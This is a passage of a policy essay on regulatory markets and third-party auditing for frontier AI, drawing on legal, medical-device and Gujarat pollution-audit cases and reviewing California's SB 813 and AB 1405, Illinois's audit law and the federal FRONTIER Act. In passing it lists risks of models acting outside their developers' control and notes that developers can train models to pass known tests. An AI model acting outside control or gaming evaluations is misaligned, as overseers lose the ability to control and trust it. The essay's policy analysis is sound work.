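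The collapse of the law firm Axiom Ince in October 2023 tested the Legal Services Board's oversight. About £60 million of clients' money was missing and about 1,400 people lost their jobs, according to the Board's *LSB orders SRA actions after £60m client money loss at Axiom Ince*. The firm had grown rapidly through mergers and acquisitions, and its owner held several of its compliance roles. The Board concluded that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors, had failed to inspect the firm's client accounts effectively, according to Legal Futures' *LSB lays out actions for SRA to avoid another Axiom Ince*.

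In May 2025 the Legal Services Board issued binding directions that gave the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) 12 months to improve and required quarterly progress reports and an assessment by outside auditors (New Law Journal, *Regulator sanctioned for Axiom Ince failings*, 2025). The Board also publicly censured the SRA and set it performance targets over its handling of another firm, SSB Group (Solicitor News, *LSB unveils tougher oversight as legal regulators face growing scrutiny*). By May 2026 the SRA was under three statutory enforcement measures at once, which the Legal Services Board (2026) called exceptional, and the Board planned to consider further action in July.

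So a government body can discipline a private regulator, and the Board went further than the SEC did with the rating agencies. But it issued its directions 19 months after the firm had closed. The Board can also seek to cancel a regulator's approval, but doing this to the SRA would leave solicitors without an obvious alternative regulator. Because switching regulators is so difficult, the SRA probably didn't have to compete by being lenient, but it is also very hard to replace.

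### One audit for five countries

Clark and Hadfield are more hopeful about the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which began full operation in 2017. A manufacturer hires one approved private auditor to check its quality management, and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept the report. The program's officials audit the auditors, partly by watching them at work. In August 2018 there were 14 auditing organizations, some still on probation.

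The number of device manufacturers in the shared audit program rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that companies will use a shared inspector when it saves them repeated audits, which supports the international half of the AI proposal. It does not show that the audits made devices safer, and Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge how well the program worked. The program's auditors check compliance with governments' own standards, which can be highly prescriptive, whereas a private AI regulator would write most of its own requirements.

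Clark and Hadfield add that an auditor would find it harder to capture five governments than one. But a mistaken audit can mislead all five at once, and each government may assume that the others are watching the auditor.

### A trial of a different way to pay

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how private pollution auditors got their work and pay, then measured the effects. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting factories to hire a certified private auditor, who takes pollution readings on three visits a year. The rules already included safeguards like those people propose for AI evaluators. For example, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

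These safeguards did not work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Evidently, many auditors weren't taking all the readings. Auditors reported particulate levels above the legal limit at only 7% of factories, while independent measurements showed that 59% were over it.

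Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
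- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply a result of the trial attracting more honest firms. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Factories had good reason to take accurate reports seriously, since the state had cut off utilities to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial.

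Some false reporting continued under the new system. Of the auditors' particulate readings, 39% fell just below the legal limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

The trial made all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat visits would do little if an auditor still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired, and without repeat visits, better-paid auditors could still take side payments.

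The trial's result raises doubts about regulatory markets, because Hadfield and Clark would let companies choose and pay their regulators, which the trial stopped factories from doing, although they would also have government check the regulators' results. A government could instead collect a fee from AI developers and assign the regulators itself. This would stop developers from rewarding leniency, but it would also stop them from rewarding lower prices or faster work, which is supposed to drive private regulators to invent better methods. Government could restore some of that incentive by paying more for accurate work, as in Gujarat, though regulators would then compete to satisfy the government instead of the developers.

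### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Across these industries, private inspectors did worst when they depended on the goodwill of the companies they inspected and hardly anyone repeated their work. They did better when someone else repeated the measurement or when the test was hard to fake. Both remedies are harder to apply to frontier AI.

In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same point in the factory, typically ten days after the auditor. A large gap between the two readings was good evidence that the auditor's report was false. Two honest red teams can attack the same model and find different weaknesses, so a disagreement between them is only weak evidence that either report is false. A government could still catch cruder cheating by repeating some of the regulator's reported attacks on the same version of the model, or by checking that the regulator ran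 its tests at all. These checks would be worth doing because auditors in Gujarat often seem to have skipped the work.

AI tests are also difficult to protect from cheating, because a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass. Clark and Hadfield suggested that private regulators keep some of the attacks they use in testing secret from clients. But a regulator that wants to keep a client has a reason to give it hints about those attacks.

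Growing leniency would also be harder to detect in AI regulation because there are so few frontier developers. Bennett and colleagues could detect a small rise in leniency because they had 28 million tests, and the research on Fitch drew on a decade of corporate bond ratings. AI regulators could become considerably more lenient before the data showed it, so government would have to decide at the start who assigns and pays them instead of waiting for signs of trouble.

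There is also little evidence for the main promised benefit, that competition would produce better ways to regulate. Garages, pollution auditors and device auditors mostly apply standards that others wrote. Rating agencies develop their own methods, but more competition may have made their ratings less accurate. The legal regulators in England and Wales also write their own rules and changed little, but they never faced enough competition to test the idea properly.

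## Compulsory purchase or voluntary certification in the laws of 2025 and 2026

The main alternative to compulsory purchase is to keep certification voluntary and reward the companies that earn it. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued for this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorize and oversee private bodies, as in a regulatory market, but each developer could decide whether to seek certification. Those that earned it would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists Ball as working at OpenAI.

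### Certification as a bargain

After an accident, a judge or jury decides how much care the developer should have taken, which the developer can't know for sure when it releases a model. Ball's proposal would reduce this uncertainty for developers that get certified. In return, they would accept audits that the law doesn't require. A developer that thought the standards were foolish could give up certification and face the uncertainty of the courts.

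Fathom sponsored the best-known attempt to write such a scheme into law, California's SB 813. The bill's supporters emphasized flexibility and public trust more than lawsuits. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, described a system in which the state chooses goals such as safety and privacy, and qualified experts verify whether AI systems meet them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said the bill would give developers who do more than the minimum a credible way to show it. Both statements appear in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026).

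Hadfield has also supported voluntary certification, and Andrew Freedman, her co-author on *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, co-founded Fathom. Her support is partly consistent with the 2019 proposal, which allowed for a voluntary start under an industry consortium. But Clark and Hadfield wanted that stage to lead to a compulsory one, which a voluntary law doesn't guarantee.

One objection to voluntary certification is that the least careful developers can opt out. Ball can answer that they would still face ordinary lawsuits without any protection. That answer is reasonable for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but lawsuits are a weak deterrent when the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

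Liability protection could also attract careless developers. A developer that expects many lawsuits has the most to gain from a certificate, provided it can find a certifier that requires few changes. Its victims would then be worse off than if the scheme did not exist. The protection that draws developers into a voluntary scheme therefore also gives them more reason to seek a lenient certifier.

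Some leading developers now want compulsory testing. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for qualified third parties to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. In an accompanying policy framework, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. The Assembly committee contrasted this with Anthropic's position in 2024, when the company wanted to develop a testing regime through trial and error first. Large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones, so their support is not purely public-spirited, but it still weakens the argument that only a voluntary scheme is politically possible.

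### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

State senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version of SB 813 closely resembled Ball's bargain. California's attorney general would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Each certifier would have needed a plan for keeping risks acceptably low in the models it certified, including the risks of cyberattacks, biological threats and models acting outside their developers' control. It would have had to withdraw certification from any model that no longer met its requirements.

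If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the plaintiff could still win by producing enough evidence to the contrary. According to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), legislators removed this rebuttable presumption when they renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and had a new state commission designate them.

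By June 2026 the bill had changed again and now required the commission to write two levels of standards, a minimum for compliance with state law and an advanced level for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also warned that supposedly voluntary standards could become regulation in practice without the public comment and court review that regulation normally requires.

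TechNet, a technology trade association, was more worried about fragmentation. Connecticut and Ohio were developing their own verification schemes, and a developer working in several states might face technically incompatible "best practices". This is a fair objection to many states writing detailed standards, but a weaker one to a voluntary scheme.

Under the final law, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs and must align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable. The law contains neither the commission nor the two levels of standards. The state Senate accepted this version 37–0 on August 30, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026.

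California had considered compulsory audits several times before. A draft of SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, would have required them to hire an outside auditor every year, but the enacted version did not. Business groups argued in 2025 that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures or rules of conduct. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to a mandate was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and how.

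California therefore decided to develop a supply of trustworthy auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Hadfield and Clark expect the requirement to create the supply, but a legislature has reason to hesitate before making companies buy a service that hardly exists.

### What California now requires

Developers do not have to hire an IVO to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly rules out this requirement. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney also calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

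The law mostly regulates the IVOs. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Every year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding or governance that could affect its independence.

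The law does not set the kind of outcome that Hadfield and Clark want a license to depend on. An earlier draft had the commission consider whether an IVO could verify that a system's level of risk was appropriate. The enacted criteria cover whether the IVO can assess risks, employs competent people and is independent of its clients. If an IVO's clients had repeated accidents, the agency could question the IVO's competence but wouldn't be legally required to act.

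Little of the liability protection remains. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can cite the audit as evidence of care, and an injured person could presumably cite any problems that the auditor found and the developer ignored. This removes much of the risk of protecting careless developers, but it leaves little reason to hire an IVO, because a court would probably have considered a serious audit anyway.

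AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public registry. To register, an auditor pays a fee and gives the agency information about its services, standards and procedures. Unlike a license in a regulatory market, registration doesn't require the auditor to show that its methods work.

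The independence rules are more specific. An auditor can't examine its own work or hold a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. It can't assign an audit to anyone who, as an employee of the client, had a major role in the subject matter during the previous 12 months. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job with a frontier developer as soon as the audit ends.

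Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these requirements by following their own profession's rules, which makes it easier for the big accounting firms to enter the market. Those firms understand conflicts of interest, but it is unclear whether they know how to test a frontier model.

### Audits without licenses

Illinois took nearly the opposite approach to California. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first state law to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the act.

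Illinois' audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Illinois developers must buy an audit, but no government body has to license the auditor. The audit is also fairly narrow because, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026), it checks whether a company follows its own published framework. A developer that promises less can therefore pass more easily. The law limits this by listing the subjects a framework must address, but it lets the developer choose many of the commitments.

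Other states have done less or have not finished legislating. Connecticut's broad AI law, which Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026) dates to May 27, includes a pilot program for IVOs. The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five of them to verify AI models, as Tech Jacks Solutions reported when the bill passed the state House. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing IVOs, and Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects a bill there in early 2027. The Massachusetts Senate has approved a provision requiring independent testing, but negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed on it by early December 2026.

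### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, comes closest to compulsory purchase. It would require each of the largest frontier developers to retain an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9925.

A developer falls under this duty if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, has earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Smaller developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending, would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own framework. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte,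 defends the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This could become a serious gap, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

| Feature | Hadfield and Clark's design | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Required outcome | A number or principle set by government | A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk |
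| Who chooses the private body | The company | The company |
| Who writes the technical requirements | The private regulator | The developer, subject to minimum federal rules |
| Who can penalize the company | The private regulator and government | Government, mostly through the courts |
| Protection of competition | Possible caps on market share and easier switching | An annual government report on the IVO market |

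The greatest difference is in the IVO's power over its client. Under the bill, the IVO would only judge whether the developer's own safety framework and safeguards were adequate. It could not write binding rules or collect fines. The bill still goes further than Illinois, because an IVO could find a developer unsafe even if the developer had kept all its promises.

At least every six months, the IVO would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to make the recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether the plan was adequate.

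Federal and participating state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million a day for each violation if the developer failed to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its reports. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to make the corrections the IVO recommends, but it does require the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might give the recommendations more force.

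In an emergency, the IVO's judgment would carry more weight. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, initially for up to 45 days. Penalties for violating the order could reach $10 million a day. Even then, the government would make the decision that Hadfield and Clark were willing to delegate in part to private regulators.

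Licensing follows their design more closely. An applicant would submit its testing methods, its procedure for correcting problems and its plan for keeping up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that these methods ensured an acceptable level of safety, and could ask expert panels for advice. The grounds for revoking a license include a misleading plan, obsolete methods and a loss of independence.

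An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified failed to meet the required outcome, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. This exception gives the IVO a strong reason to write down what it finds, because claiming that it didn't know about a problem wouldn't protect its license.

The outcome itself is vague. The bill defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. But it weighs that risk against the model's expected benefits. A hypothetical model with a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could pass if its expected benefits were $500 billion, because its expected damage would be $100 billion.

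An IVO would therefore have to estimate a model's economic value as well as its dangers, and a client could often argue that the benefits were larger. Hadfield's proposed outcome for biological weapons at least concerns something a red team can investigate. Even that investigation would be difficult, because evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still hard to design (Center for Democracy and Technology, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026).

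The developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it. For smaller developers' annual audits, the bill bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result. For IVOs, it leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Those rules would have to cover funding, revenue, staff and leadership, and an applicant would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry. An IVO that depended on fees from a few AI companies probably could not show strict independence.

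The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. The first IVO would have more reason to be honest if a different IVO did this work regularly, but the bill doesn't require the extra assessments to be regular or to be done by a different IVO.

The federal bill also gives licensed IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Developers get no such protection, whereas California's 2025 proposal would have rewarded developers that obtained a certificate. Immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter a risky business, but losing their license would then be nearly the only penalty for careless work.

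### One federal rule instead of many

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. SB 813 might survive, since it places no duty on developers.

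This addresses TechNet's complaint about fragmentation, but it depends on one new federal office. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the office used all 180 days allowed for writing the licensing rules, the duty would begin at least a year and a half after the bill became law. If the office never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin, and states could not fill the gap with their own audit laws.

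Fathom welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification, although the bill would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

A voluntary arrangement will take effect sooner. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know everything the auditors should check.
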